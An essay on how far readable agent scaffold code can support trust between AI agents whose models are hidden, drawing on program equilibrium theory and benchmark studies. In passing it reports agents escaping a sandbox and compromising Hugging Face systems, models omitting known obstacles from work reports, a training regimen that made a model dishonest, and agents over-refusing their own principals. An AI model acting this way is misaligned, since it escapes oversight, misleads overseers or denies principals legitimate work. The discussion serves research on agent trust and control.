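# Readable scaffold code as a partial substitute for weight transparency in trust between AI agents

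## Scaffolds, models and the problem of trusting another agent

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for a person or company by taking a series of actions, such as searching, writing messages, placing orders and moving money. Most agents today have two parts. One is a large language model, a trained neural network whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspecting it. The other is the ordinary program code around the model, which any programmer could read if its owner published it. Agents with different owners are beginning to deal with one another, and each side wants to know beforehand how the other will act. Publishing the code is one way to show this, but the model stays hidden, so it is unclear how much trust the code can support.

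### The two parts of an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a *model* as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is the text, images or video given to the model, and a language model's output is text. The *weights*, often hundreds of billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine which function the model is. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can compute the model's output for any input. But no single weight stands for a rule such as "pay on time", and a person can't tell by reading the weights whether the model follows such a rule.

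On its own, a model only responds to prompts. It keeps no record between calls and cannot act on anything outside them, such as a bank account. According to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a model needs at least two things to become an agent, which are memory that carries state across calls and tools that act on the world. Code supplies both, usually in a loop that assembles a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action named in its output, records the result and repeats. This code and the fixed prompts together make up the *scaffold*.

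Many authors say "harness" instead of "scaffold", and some use both words for different things. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Gertler and colleagues argue that the two can't be separated in practice, because a running agent keeps reassembling its own prompts. The distinction hardly matters for trust, since an outsider would want to see both, so "scaffold" can cover everything except the model.

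Gertler and colleagues point out that attributing an action to an agent first requires identifying the system that acted. That system is a particular model in a particular scaffold, and the agent's *operator*, whoever runs it, can change either one. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), developers change scaffold code much more often than they retrain models, and a single update can alter which tools an agent has or when it stops, even if the model stays the same.

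Some parts of a scaffold also constrain the agent more strongly than others. An English sentence in the prompt ("never pay before delivery") is just input to the model, which may or may not act on it. A check that must always happen has to be written in code, outside the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) therefore recommends letting ordinary code handle the sensitive steps and not relying on what the model reports. A *binding rule* is a rule in the scaffold that holds whatever the model outputs.

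### A buyer's agent

Take a company whose agent buys used office equipment. Stripped to the part that handles payment, its scaffold might look like this:

```python
LIMIT = 500
INSTRUCTIONS = "Release the money if the seller has dealt fairly."

def settle(order, messages):
    if order.price > LIMIT:
        return "refuse"                          # binding rule
    if not courier_confirms(order):
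        return "wait"                            # binding rule
    answer = model(INSTRUCTIONS + order.text + messages)   # model call
    if answer == "release":
        return pay(order.seller, order.price)
    return "withhold"
```

Another firm's agent offers to sell a printer. If the price is 620, the function stops at its first test, and nothing in the seller's messages can change that because the model hasn't been called yet. If the price is 400, the function passes the first test and returns "wait" until the courier confirms delivery. It reaches the line with `model(...)` only after that confirmation. This line is a *model call*, a point in the scaffold where the model's output decides what happens next. The seller gets 400 if the output is "release" and nothing if it is anything else, including gibberish.

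The seller's agent is the *counterpart* here, meaning the other agent, or its owner, that must decide whether to trust this one. It has to find out whether the money will come once the printer has gone, and the listing offers little evidence of that. Both binding rules protect the buyer by specifying when money will *not* move. No line guarantees payment, and everything the seller cares about depends on one call to a function whose contents are not in the listing.

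The seller has reason to be cautious. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents to receive little trust by default. Agents can persuade, deceive and obscure what they are doing. People can also deploy them from a distance and create or delete them easily, so a seller who isn't paid may find that the agent no longer exists.

### What the weights would give a counterpart

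Suppose the buyer's operator published the model's weights as well. The seller could then run the model on a thousand invented orders, using the same prompt as the listing, and count how often it answers "release". Hammond and colleagues note more generally that such testing is possible even with a black box, because one can run the same code many times on different inputs before dealing with it. Many operators could not publish the weights, however, because they rent access to a model from its developer and never hold them.

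If the seller tests the model on a thousand orders and 990 end in payment, the seller has a decent estimate of how often the model will pay on similar orders. But each test covers only the input that was used, and the real order, with its real messages, will be new. A model could pay reliably except when the price is above 450 or when a particular supplier's name appears, and a thousand tests without that trigger would all end in payment. The seller would also need the scaffold to run the tests, because the scaffold composes the context that the model's answer depends on.

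Access to the weights also makes it possible to look inside the model while it runs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and they have put a demonstration online. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate internal states into readable text. These readings are partial, because an observer can learn that the concept "refund" is active in the middle of a computation without learning what the model will do about the invoice.

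No one seems close to a full account of how neural networks work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for one, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards work that safety teams can use soon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before answering is a weaker fallback than it used to be. Lindsey worries that more of the thinking now happens internally.

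So disclosed weights would let the seller run and probe the buyer's model, but the seller couldn't read them to work out what the buyer's agent will do in cases nobody has tried. Source code can be read that way. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe it as a written specification of how a program will behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, have procurement and personal-finance agents in mind, and contrast opaque weights with code, which a reader can inspect, test and in some cases formally verify.

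The listing contains a single call to `pay`, and the function exits before that line for any order above 500. Provided `pay` sends exactly the sum in its second argument, `settle` cannot make a payment above 500, for any order and any model. Reading the code establishes this, which no number of test runs could do. Readable code is supposed to supply this kind of knowledge in place of readable weights, but the knowledge does not extend to a model's internal reasoning, which, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes, is not itself code.

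### The game between buyer and seller

How much the seller should care depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose the seller can fill the box with the goods or with scrap, and the courier confirms only that a box has arrived. The buyer's agent pays or withholds before anyone opens it. Each side therefore chooses without knowing the other's choice. With the buyer's payoff first, the outcomes are:

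| | Seller sends goods | Seller sends scrap |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Buyer withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, paying and sending the goods count as cooperating. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1), and it lowers the other's payoff by 3. Both can work this out, so both defect and get 0, the same as if they had not traded. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

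What the seller needs to learn now depends on the kind of seller. An honest seller, which will either send the goods or not deal, only needs to know the probability *p* that the buyer will pay. Sending the goods earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, which is better than not dealing whenever *p* is above one third. Test runs on disclosed weights could provide an estimate of *p*.

If a seller simply maximises its payoff, a guarantee of payment makes things worse, because the seller can send a box of scrap and still be paid. CooperateBot, the simplest program that Critch and colleagues discuss, ignores its opponent and always returns "cooperate", which makes it easy to read and easy to exploit. Transparency alone therefore does not produce cooperation. The buyer's choice has to depend on what the seller does, and the seller has to be able to see that it does.

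### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that code can express this dependence. In his version of the game, each owner writes a program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it outputs an action. Tennenholtz drew on von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Researchers now call such games open-source games.

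A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the owners choose programs. Formally, let *U*₁ be the first owner's expected payoff. Then (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a program equilibrium if no program *p*₁′ satisfies *U*₁(*p*₁′, *p*₂) > *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂), and likewise for the second owner.

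Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma fits in three lines:

```python
def program(my_code, other_code):
    if other_code == my_code: return "cooperate"
    else: return "defect"
```

If both owners submit this program, the two texts match, both programs return "cooperate", and each owner gets 2. If the seller's owner submits any other text while the buyer's owner keeps the original, the comparison fails and the buyer's program defects. The seller's owner then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. The payoff of 3 that made defection tempting is out of reach, because it requires the buyer's program to cooperate, and that program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. An owner who deviates alone gets at most 0 instead of 2, so neither has a reason to deviate. The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so it works for any Prisoner's Dilemma.

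The program is older than the concept, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs of this type can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies, including random ones, can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the buyer and seller's game, that minimum is 0.

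These conditions don't require the outcome to be fair. Suppose the seller's program always sends the goods and the buyer's program pays half the time. The seller averages 0.5 and the buyer 2.5. Both payoffs are above the floor, so this is also a program equilibrium if each program defects whenever the other is changed. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible in a single encounter, but cooperation is not the only stable result.

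The copy test is also brittle. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Later authors have therefore designed programs that, instead of comparing text, prove what the other program will do or, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), simulate it.

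Agents built on language models raise a deeper problem, because the theorem assumes that the whole decision is in the code. Tennenholtz's programs can act at random, but the other side can still read the probabilities in the text. The buyer's scaffold calls a model to make the decision. Suppose both owners keep the copy test but replace `return "cooperate"` with `return model(prompt)`. If both models are well-behaved, each side still gets 2. Now suppose the seller's operator swaps in a model that always outputs "defect". The scaffolds are unchanged, so they still match. The buyer's model cooperates, so the seller gets 3 and the buyer gets −1. Deviating, which could earn at most 0 in Tennenholtz's game, is now the seller's most profitable move.

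His set-up also includes a computer that receives both programs and runs them as submitted. Agents on their owners' servers have no such computer between them, so an operator could show one program and run another. Preventing this would require something like remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the code it has loaded. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that mutual transparency between programs had yet to find practical applications.

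An operator who publishes a scaffold like the buyer's is trying to make a *commitment*, a step that makes it impossible or disadvantageous to go back on a stated course of action. A commitment is *credible* if others have reason to believe it. For the seller, credibility depends on how much of the buyer's behaviour a reader can infer from code built around a hidden model, how much of the behaviour the code seems to guarantee could be undone by that model, and what besides the code would give the seller reason to believe the commitment.

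## How much of an agent's behaviour its scaffold decides

Reading the buyer's scaffold helps the seller only where the scaffold, rather than the model, determines what happens. The scaffold determined most of the procedure in the function `settle`, because the code fixed every step and called the model once. Many agents instead run a loop in which the model picks each action.

### The parts of a scaffold

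Rewritten in this style, the buyer's agent might look like this:

```python
PROMPT = "Buy used office equipment. Never pay before delivery."     # fixed prompt
TOOLS = {"search": search, "write": write_to_seller, "pay": pay_order}  # tool list

def run(order):
    model = small_model if order.price < 100 else large_model   # routing
    notes = load_notes(order.seller)                            # memory
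    for step in range(40):                                      # stopping rule
        action, text = model(PROMPT, TOOLS, order, notes)       # model call
        if action == "done":
            break
        if action not in TOOLS:
            continue
        if action == "pay" and not allowed(order):              # permission check
            continue
        notes.append(TOOLS[action](order, text))
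    save_notes(order.seller, notes)
```

The function `allowed` applies the two old tests: the price is at most 500 and the courier has confirmed delivery.

The *fixed prompt* is only advice to the model. If the operator deleted the call to `allowed`, the sentence "Never pay before delivery" would look just as reassuring, but nothing would enforce it.

The *tool list* limits which actions the agent can take. If the model outputs a call to "threaten", nothing happens, because the list has no function of that name. How much the list limits the agent depends on its broadest tool. Tools for searching, writing and paying allow only a narrow range of actions, but a tool that runs arbitrary programs lets the model write any missing function itself, unless something outside the scaffold restricts those programs.

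A *permission check* binds the model if ordinary code performs it, as `allowed` does. Some scaffolds have a second model do the check instead, and its output is as uncertain as the first model's. Others ask a person for approval, which also binds the model, but the counterpart then has to guess what the person will do.

*Routing* determines which model handles a job, here based on the price, but not what that model answers. The routing line still matters to a seller who has dealt with the buyer before, because ten smooth sales at 80 all involved the small model and are poor evidence of how a different model would handle a sale at 400.

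*Memory* controls what the model sees of the past. If the scaffold's code records payments and deliveries, the model gets an accurate history. If the model writes its own notes, the scaffold presents any false note ("this seller never delivered") as fact in the next deal. In both cases, the model can ignore what it is shown.

The *stopping rule* is only partly binding. The agent cannot run past 40 steps whatever the model outputs, but the model can end the job earlier by answering "done", even when the printer has arrived and payment is due. The seller has the same problem with `settle`. The binding parts of the scaffold limit what the model sees and which of its outputs take effect, but the model still chooses among the permitted actions.

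### From fixed workflow to open loop

Scaffolds differ in how many such choices they leave to the model. In a fixed workflow, code determines each step and the model at most fills in text or answers a narrow question. `settle`, with its single model call, is close to this. `run` is an open loop in which the model can choose among three tools up to 40 times, which allows more than 10¹⁹ sequences of tool calls, even ignoring differences in message content. Many scaffolds fall between these two, for instance when code fixes the stages of a purchase and the model works freely within each stage.

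The same check can guarantee less in a loop. `settle` returns after one payment, so its limit of 500 caps the whole deal. `run` could pay for the same order at each of up to 40 steps, for a total of 20,000, unless `pay_order` refuses duplicates. The line containing the limit doesn't show whether it caps the whole deal or only each payment.

Four well-known open-source scaffolds, Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw, are close to the open-loop end. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) examines them alongside TinyAgent, a teaching scaffold of about 600 lines that already has tools, memory, planning and subagents. Pi and OpenCode have moderately sized codebases. Pi is the most minimal of the four, and OpenCode adds a shared server for different client programs. Hermes and OpenClaw are larger because they are personal assistants as well as coding agents, with chat connections,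 personal memory and scheduled wake-ups. OpenClaw, the heaviest, supports more than 30 chat channels. All four scaffolds can read, edit and execute code, so their tool lists alone do little to restrict the model.

A patient programmer could read TinyAgent in an afternoon. The larger scaffolds are harder to read, and they change quickly. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026), an audit of 246 open-source repositories, reports that by September Pi had about 6,400 commits (recorded changes), OpenCode 16,000 and Hermes 36,000. Hermes's repository was 14 months old, so it averaged more than 80 commits a day. Grootendorst pinned the comparison to exact versions for this reason, and a counterpart would have to do the same. Hermes also feeds skills it has acquired back into its memory, so two copies of the same version can diverge.

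### One model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's own interface, and 70.3% in the standard scaffold that the organisers use to compare developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in a scaffold adapted to Google's interface and 49.8% in the standard one.

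The two scaffolds differ mostly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, whereas the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model in that test, scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. In the adapted one it scored above 98% at both settings, and the run at maximum effort cost about a third less. OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining reasoning and switching on compaction. These are tiny changes in code, and a reader could see both settings without knowing that they triple the score, since that depends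 on how the model uses what it remembers.

Coding benchmarks allow comparisons across more scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which model and scaffold produced each public entry on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real issues from open-source software projects. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard spanned only 8.8 points. Larger gaps appear between scaffolds built for the task and general ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% on such a switch and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

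Different teams submitted those leaderboard entries, and a better team may have picked both a better scaffold and better settings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which three models each did the same 15 customer-service tasks for a shop in four scaffolds, with the same simulated customer. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average reward from 0.667 to 0.400. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference is four tasks with one attempt at each, but the same scaffold came last for all three models.

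None of this establishes how the scaffold's influence compares with the model's. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated both by treating an agent's ability as a sum:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

Ability minus the difficulty of a task gives the log-odds that the agent solves it. Bulut then computed how much of the variation in ability between agents comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. On 166 SWE-bench runs, the model's share was 53% and the scaffold's was 38%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could barely separate their effects. In the 35 runs with adequate overlap between models and scaffolds, the shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pairing, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0,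 a set of computer terminal tasks with far more overlap, the shares were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pairing.

The scaffold matters a lot, though less than the model. Its share of the variance depends on which models are in the pool. The SWE-bench runs go back to 2023, so the pool mixes weak old models with strong new ones, and the differences between models outweigh everything else. Bulut's estimates for the 35 overlapping runs imply that, on a task an average agent solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation above average raises the chance of success to about 72%, and a model one standard deviation above average raises it to about 91%.

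The pair effect is small, but it limits what anyone can learn from a scaffold alone. Liu and colleagues found that which of two scaffolds was better sometimes depended on the model. In Bulut's data, an agent by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%, although GPT-4o reached 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds. Entries with the same labels may not even describe the same agent, since Liu and colleagues found three that named the same EPAM scaffold and model but solved 198, 277 and 314 issues.

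Researchers disagree about how well rankings of models survive a change of scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison by Ndzomga of more than 70 model configurations over 33 scaffolds, in which the models' absolute scores changed but their order stayed stable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Across 22 benchmarks, they estimated how reliably a test ranks complete agents, each a model in a fixed scaffold, at between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. For models considered apart from any scaffold, the estimates ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, though the low figures partly reflect limited data, since many of the benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds. Under both accounts, a record of how the buyer's agent performed covers one model in one scaffold, so it becomes less useful to a seller when the operator changes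 either.

Zaninotto also cites a test from Composio, a company that sells tools for agents, in which one model's success rate ranged from 68% to 88% across eight scaffolds. The test had only 25 tasks, so the gap is five tasks. The result agrees with the studies above but adds little to them.

### Ability and disposition

All these tests measure ability, meaning whether an agent can do a task. The seller doesn't doubt that the buyer's agent can pay, but is unsure of its disposition, or what it tends to do when its own side would gain by letting the other side down. Better scores don't settle this, because a better memory could help an agent keep its promises or help it find a pretext in the seller's old messages for breaking them.

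Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, come closer to testing disposition. They tested 13 models as agents acting for one person, the principal, while talking to an outsider with other interests. In one case, the principal is selling a used car for 15,000 dollars but would secretly accept 12,000. The outsider, played by another model, asks for the lowest price and then invents a deadline. Li and Shi counted leaking a secret or giving way under pressure as harm. They also counted refusing a reasonable request from the principal, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly by refusing everything.

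Each model ran without loyalty instructions, then with a fixed prompt of seven rules, and then with those rules plus a tag on every message identifying the speaker. The rules include treating the outsider as an unverifiable stranger and never offering the principal's true limit. With the same rules, Mistral-Large did harm in 6% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 79%. Without the rules, the rates were 9% and 72%, so most of the difference between the models already existed without the prompt.

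Nine of the models were selective, refusing the outsider's probing but still doing what the principal asked. Three refused so broadly that they failed their own principals, and the rules made this worse. GPT-5-mini's harm rose from 44% to 76%. Li and Shi conclude that the prompt amplifies whatever selectivity a model already has and does not create it. The evidence that it does not create selectivity is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies it. Among the nine selective models, the rules made no significant difference overall. Harm fell from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 11% to 19% for Claude Opus, and these are single runs.

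On 12 cases designed to provoke the problem, the agent refused its own principal in nine with the rules alone, and adding the one-line speaker tag cut this to three. With the tag, the scaffold supplies the speaker's identity, which the model would otherwise have to guess, but the model still decides what to do with that information.

A counterpart is also not looking for loyalty to a principal. In the game between buyer and seller, withholding the money always pays the buyer more, so a perfectly loyal buyer's agent would withhold it unless its principal had told it to deal fairly. If the seller found Li and Shi's rules in the buyer's prompt, it would learn that the operator wants the agent to be suspicious of sellers, but not whether the model would bargain sensibly or refuse to discuss the invoice at all.

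Instructions sometimes change a disposition that a counterpart would care about. According to OpenAI's system card, discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Instructions in a prompt can therefore work, at least when the model's developer also writes the scaffold and can try different wordings until one helps. But OpenAI learned that these instructions worked by testing them with the model. An outsider who reads the same instructions in another operator's scaffold, without knowing which model it runs, learns mainly that the operator was aware of the problem.

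Changes in training can alter an agent's disposition without any change to its scaffold. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of a training regimen for Claude Opus 4.7 that was meant to improve business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, but contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped the regimen for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. An operator who upgraded from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have changed how its agent treats sellers while editing, at most, the model name in the scaffold.

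### Abilities that move into the model

Some engineers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argues that capabilities are moving into the model, while permissions, sandboxing (confining a program so it cannot affect anything outside) and policy must remain outside it. If capabilities are moving into the model, readers will learn less and less from the scaffold's code about how the agent works.

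The evidence for the shift is mixed. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, the best score of OpenAI's Astra models rose from 62.7% to 70.3% between September and November 2026, so the newer model needed less help. The gap to the adapted scaffold also shrank, from about 37 points to 30, but it had to shrink somewhat because the adapted score was already 99.9% and could barely rise. Gemini 4 Argon still gained almost 48 points from its adapted scaffold. Faisal also reports that the winning paper in this year's ARC Prize uses the older kind of scaffold work, giving a model the complete history of what it saw and did and letting it search that history with code.

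Even when a scaffold's code is public, the memory it carries forward may be unreadable. The standard scaffold carries forward notes, which an operator could show to a counterpart. The adapted one carries forward reasoning state that ARC Prize describes as opaque, so anyone reading the code can see that the state is passed along but not what it contains.

Shaket's second claim looks more reassuring for a counterpart, since permissions are the part of a scaffold that restricts what the agent can do. The article's example is a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at a leading AI company escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As a model becomes more capable, its operator has more reason to enforce limits from outside it.

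Operators have an incentive to keep only the limits that protect themselves. Suppose a buyer's scaffold contains a spending limit and a fixed sequence: agree a price, wait for delivery, inspect, pay. Once the model can plan a purchase on its own, the operator may delete the sequence and keep the limit. The limit still protects the buyer's money, but the seller loses the only part of the code it had a use for, the step that led from a successful inspection to payment. Counterparts can still have as much to read when models become more capable, but only if operators deliberately keep such steps in the code for their benefit.

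### Which scaffolds are public

Pi, OpenCode, Hermes, OpenClaw, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex all publish their source. However, a public repository doesn't always contain the whole program. Zaninotto's list also includes Anthropic's Claude Code, whose repository had 850 commits, compared with about 11,000 for Codex. Anthropic has used that repository largely for plugins, documentation and bug reports, and has distributed Claude Code itself as a proprietary product.

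These are coding agents and personal assistants, whereas the agents that already deal with outsiders are mostly commercial services. Li and Shi list several, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone for its customers, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls shops to ask about prices. These services run on their companies' servers, so the shops they call can't read their code. Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep that code private.

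An open-source scaffold is also only part of what an operator runs. Grootendorst counts the core of each codebase separately from its plugins, which can add a great deal, and operators write their own prompts and permission settings. A seller who learns that the buyer's agent runs on OpenClaw v2026.10.3 can look up how the loop works, but the spending limit, the instruction about fair dealing and any rule that triggers payment would be in the buyer's own files.

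## What can be inferred from the code when the model is hidden

Suppose the buyer's operator publishes the whole scaffold, including its prompts and payment settings, but keeps the model hidden. The seller can't predict what the agent will do, because the same scaffold behaves differently with different models. But the seller can work out the range of things the agent might do, which is enough for some purposes.

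### One scaffold, many possible agents

An agent *s*[*m*] consists of a scaffold *s* and a model *m*. The seller knows *s* but not *m*, so it must consider how the agent could behave with each model that *s* might call. A claim about the agent is a *guarantee* if it holds for every *m*, including models that are broken, hostile or output random text. It is *conditional* if it holds only for models with some property, such as honesty.

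By this test, the limits in `settle` are guarantees, because no model output can make the function break them. It never pays more than 500, never pays before the courier confirms delivery, and never pays more than once per run.

The claim that matters most to the seller, that payment follows delivery, holds only if the model is honest and competent. An honest model answers as the instruction asks, even though withholding would earn its owner more. But if it answers "Release." with a capital letter and a full stop, the answer fails the test `answer == "release"`, and the function withholds the money. The seller can't tell this mistake from a refusal from the outside.

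Conditional claims are still useful because the code narrows down what the seller must believe about the model. With `settle`, the seller only has to believe that the model will output one particular word given this prompt, order and messages. With the open loop `run`, the model must also notice that the printer has arrived and choose to pay before the loop ends. Payment depends on the model's honesty in both scaffolds, but an honest model can fail in more ways with `run`.

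A guarantee can depend on a function whose workings the listing doesn't show, as with `courier_confirms`. If the function looks up a record in the courier's system, the rule against paying before delivery holds whatever model the scaffold runs. If it uses a language model to judge from the courier's email whether the parcel has arrived, the rule depends on a second hidden model. The seller has to trace every function that a rule relies on back to ordinary code or a party the seller already trusts.

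### Limits are easier to guarantee than actions

The seller knows that payment won't come before delivery, but not whether it will come afterward. To rule out an action, code needs a test before every line that performs it, as `settle` has before its single call to `pay`.

Code can guarantee an action only if every step leading to it goes through regardless of the model's output. A single model call whose answer can send the program elsewhere gives the model a veto, which takes no cunning to use. If the action is a payment, the model can block it by answering "withhold", by returning gibberish, or by not responding, since the function can't reach its next line until the call returns. The operator can add a timeout that pays after an hour without an answer, but a model that answers "withhold" within the hour still stops the payment.

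If the operator deletes the model call, so that confirmed delivery leads straight to `pay`, the code guarantees payment after delivery, provided that the buyer's account holds enough money and something calls `settle`. If the agent's main loop lets the model decide when to call `settle`, the model can again prevent payment by not calling it.

When the model is hidden, how much the scaffold code can reassure a counterpart depends on the harm the counterpart fears. A few lines of code can rule out harmful acts, such as overcharging a card or forwarding a confidential document. Failing to pay is an omission, and a check that only blocks actions can't prevent it. Sometimes the parties can rearrange a deal so that the harm requires an act. For example, the buyer could deposit the payment with a third party, which forwards it to the seller unless the buyer's agent files an objection. The agent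 could then withhold the money only by objecting, and its scaffold can block objections once the courier has confirmed delivery.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Whether a seller gains anything from partial knowledge of the buyer's agent also depends on what the buyer's operator could change without the seller noticing. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem. They worry about collusion between AI agents, so they treat cooperation as the danger, but the mathematics is the same if cooperation is welcome.

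A variant of Tennenholtz's game assumes that both owners pick from a finite list of programs, Σ, which both know. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, meaning a probability for each program in Σ, instead of the opponent's text. A *transparency map* τ determines which belief a program receives for each possible opponent. If the owners submit π₁ and π₂, the first program runs on the belief τ₁(π₂) and the second on τ₂(π₁), and their actions earn the usual payoffs.

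Under full transparency, the map from programs to beliefs assigns probability 1 to the submitted program, so the game is the same as Tennenholtz's. If the map returns the same belief for every program, the reader learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. There are many intermediate cases, such as when the reader knows only which company built the agent.

Σ also contains, for each action, a program that always plays it. Owners can therefore submit programs that ignore what they receive, so every equilibrium of the ordinary game remains one under every transparency map. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and transparency can only add others.

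The central definition is that of an *undetectable deviation*, a change in what an agent does that leaves everything its counterpart observes unchanged. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every action *x*, there is a program ρ in Σ such that

- τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so that player 2 receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
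- ρ plays *x* when it receives μ.

According to the theorem, if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (in which neither owner randomizes between programs) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

The proof starts from a pure equilibrium in which programs π₁ and π₂ play the actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂ in the ordinary game. By assumption, player 1 could submit a program ρ that plays *x* in this encounter and that player 2 cannot distinguish from π₁. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and still play *a*₂, so player 1 would get the payoff of *x* against *a*₂. Since π₁ is part of an equilibrium, switching to ρ can't increase player 1's payoff, so *a*₁ must already be as good a reply as *x*. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two actions are best replies to each other and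 form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, constant programs reproduce all of its pure equilibria.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every pure equilibrium if even one of them has undetectable deviations. That player defects by the earlier argument. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but can secure at least 0 by submitting the program that always defects, so it defects too.

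Duclaux and colleagues use black-box testing as an example. An owner can change a program's behaviour on every untested input without being detected, so tests such as the seller's thousand trial orders deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real orders.

### From programs to scaffolds

Their paper doesn't discuss scaffolds, so this is an application of the theorem, not one of the paper's results. If a program consists of a scaffold and a model, and the counterpart sees only the scaffold, then two agents with the same scaffold and different models look identical to it. An operator has undetectable deviations if, for every scaffold it could show, every observation the agent could make and every action the agent could take, some available model would make the agent take that action.

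Once the courier has confirmed delivery of a 400 printer, `settle` fits this description, and whether it pays depends on the model. If the seller's agent also leaves its decision to a model, the theorem applies to the deal. The only pure equilibrium outcome is then that the seller ships scrap and the buyer withholds payment, as would happen if neither side had published any code.

The condition no longer holds when a binding rule in the scaffold's code determines the decisive action. Suppose each scaffold compares the other's code with its own, as in Tennenholtz's example. If the two match, it cooperates through a line of code that calls no model. Swapping the model then does not affect this decision, and changing the line breaks the match, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium again. The models can still find the printer, negotiate the price and write the messages.

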